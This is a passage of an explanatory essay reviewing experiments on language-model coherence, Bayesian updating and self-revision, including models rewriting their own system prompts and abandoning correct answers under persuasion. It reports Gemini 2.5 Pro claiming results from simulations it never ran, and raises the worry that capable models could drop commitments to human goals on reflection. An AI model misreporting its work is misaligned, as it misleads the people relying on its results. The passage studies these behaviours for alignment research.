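In the diabetes experiment, the models had to answer with a single character, which left no room to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told each model the prior and the exact probabilities of every result. The models updated badly without reasoning, but newer ones came close to the correct posterior when they could reason. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it hadn't run, but it matched the ideal Bayesian's performance once it could run code.

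Coherence also depended on whether the researchers asked related questions in the same conversation. When they used separate conversations, the answers were open to a Dutch book in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every model and type of test. Within a single conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma, a smaller open model. So a model may have something like coherent beliefs within a conversation but not across conversations. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models also violate the martingale property, which is essentially the weaker form of van Fraassen's Reflection.

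These experiments test how models update, and the protein experiment supplied the prior. They don't show which prior a model would choose, or whether it would keep the one it had.

### What happens when models revise themselves

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, an early attempt to study reflection directly, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion, for every pair in a set of six. Some answers formed a cycle, such as preferring a Village to a Smithy, a Smithy to a Market, and a Market to a Village. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, always chose to, however they phrased the question. The researchers worried that more capable models might likewise drop an unstable commitment to human goals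 once they examined it, but called their results very preliminary.

A later study, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model had nine runs, some with no assigned goal and others with instructions to make itself happier or better. It could test each draft and stop whenever it found no further improvement to make.

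For five of the models, Stroganov also tested some of the changes from the runs that aimed at a better version. Each model, using its old prompt, compared an answer produced under that prompt with one produced under the new prompt, without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop, out of 9 | Preferred the new version | Preferred the old version | No consistent preference |
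|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

An ideal agent like the one in Brown's proof never builds a successor that it expects to do worse. GPT-5.1 often installed a version whose answers it liked less than its own in blind comparisons. In one run, GPT-4o was still rewriting its prompt after 101 versions, although the test found that it didn't consistently prefer or dislike any change in its answers. None of the models mentioned in their notes that a single test conversation might be misleading. There were few comparisons, and most of Claude Opus's successes came from its first change, when the old prompt was empty.

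All six models wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, and these values usually lasted through the revisions. But Stroganov analyzed only the content of the prompts and didn't test whether the models then acted on those values. The experiment also didn't change the models' weights, which contain most of whatever serves as a prior.

Reflection can also change a model's mind for the worse. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then showed it an argument for a wrong option. Seven frontier models abandoned their correct answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, and more often when told that the argument was their own. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found similar instability in moral judgements. No frontier model it tested met all four of its conditions for coherent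 judgements in all three scenarios. The conditions included staying stable and responding more strongly to higher stakes.

None of this counts for or against the theorems about idealised agents. Brown proves what follows if an agent has coherent probabilities and acts on them, so an incoherent model can't be a counterexample. The experiments can show whether those assumptions hold for a particular model. Where they fail, the proof gives no reason to expect the model either to keep its prior or to adopt a better one. If a model notices that its preferences among three Dominion cards form a cycle, it can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Each reversal produces a different ranking, and all three rankings are equally consistent, so the wish to be consistent gives the model no reason to choose one over another.

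If models become more coherent as they reason better, as the results of Filbry and colleagues suggest may already be happening, the theorems will describe them more closely. Designers would then have less reason to hope that a model will abandon a bad prior by itself. Training can still change a model's prior even if the model would not choose the change, so designers can keep correcting mistakes as long as they control the training and can recognise them.
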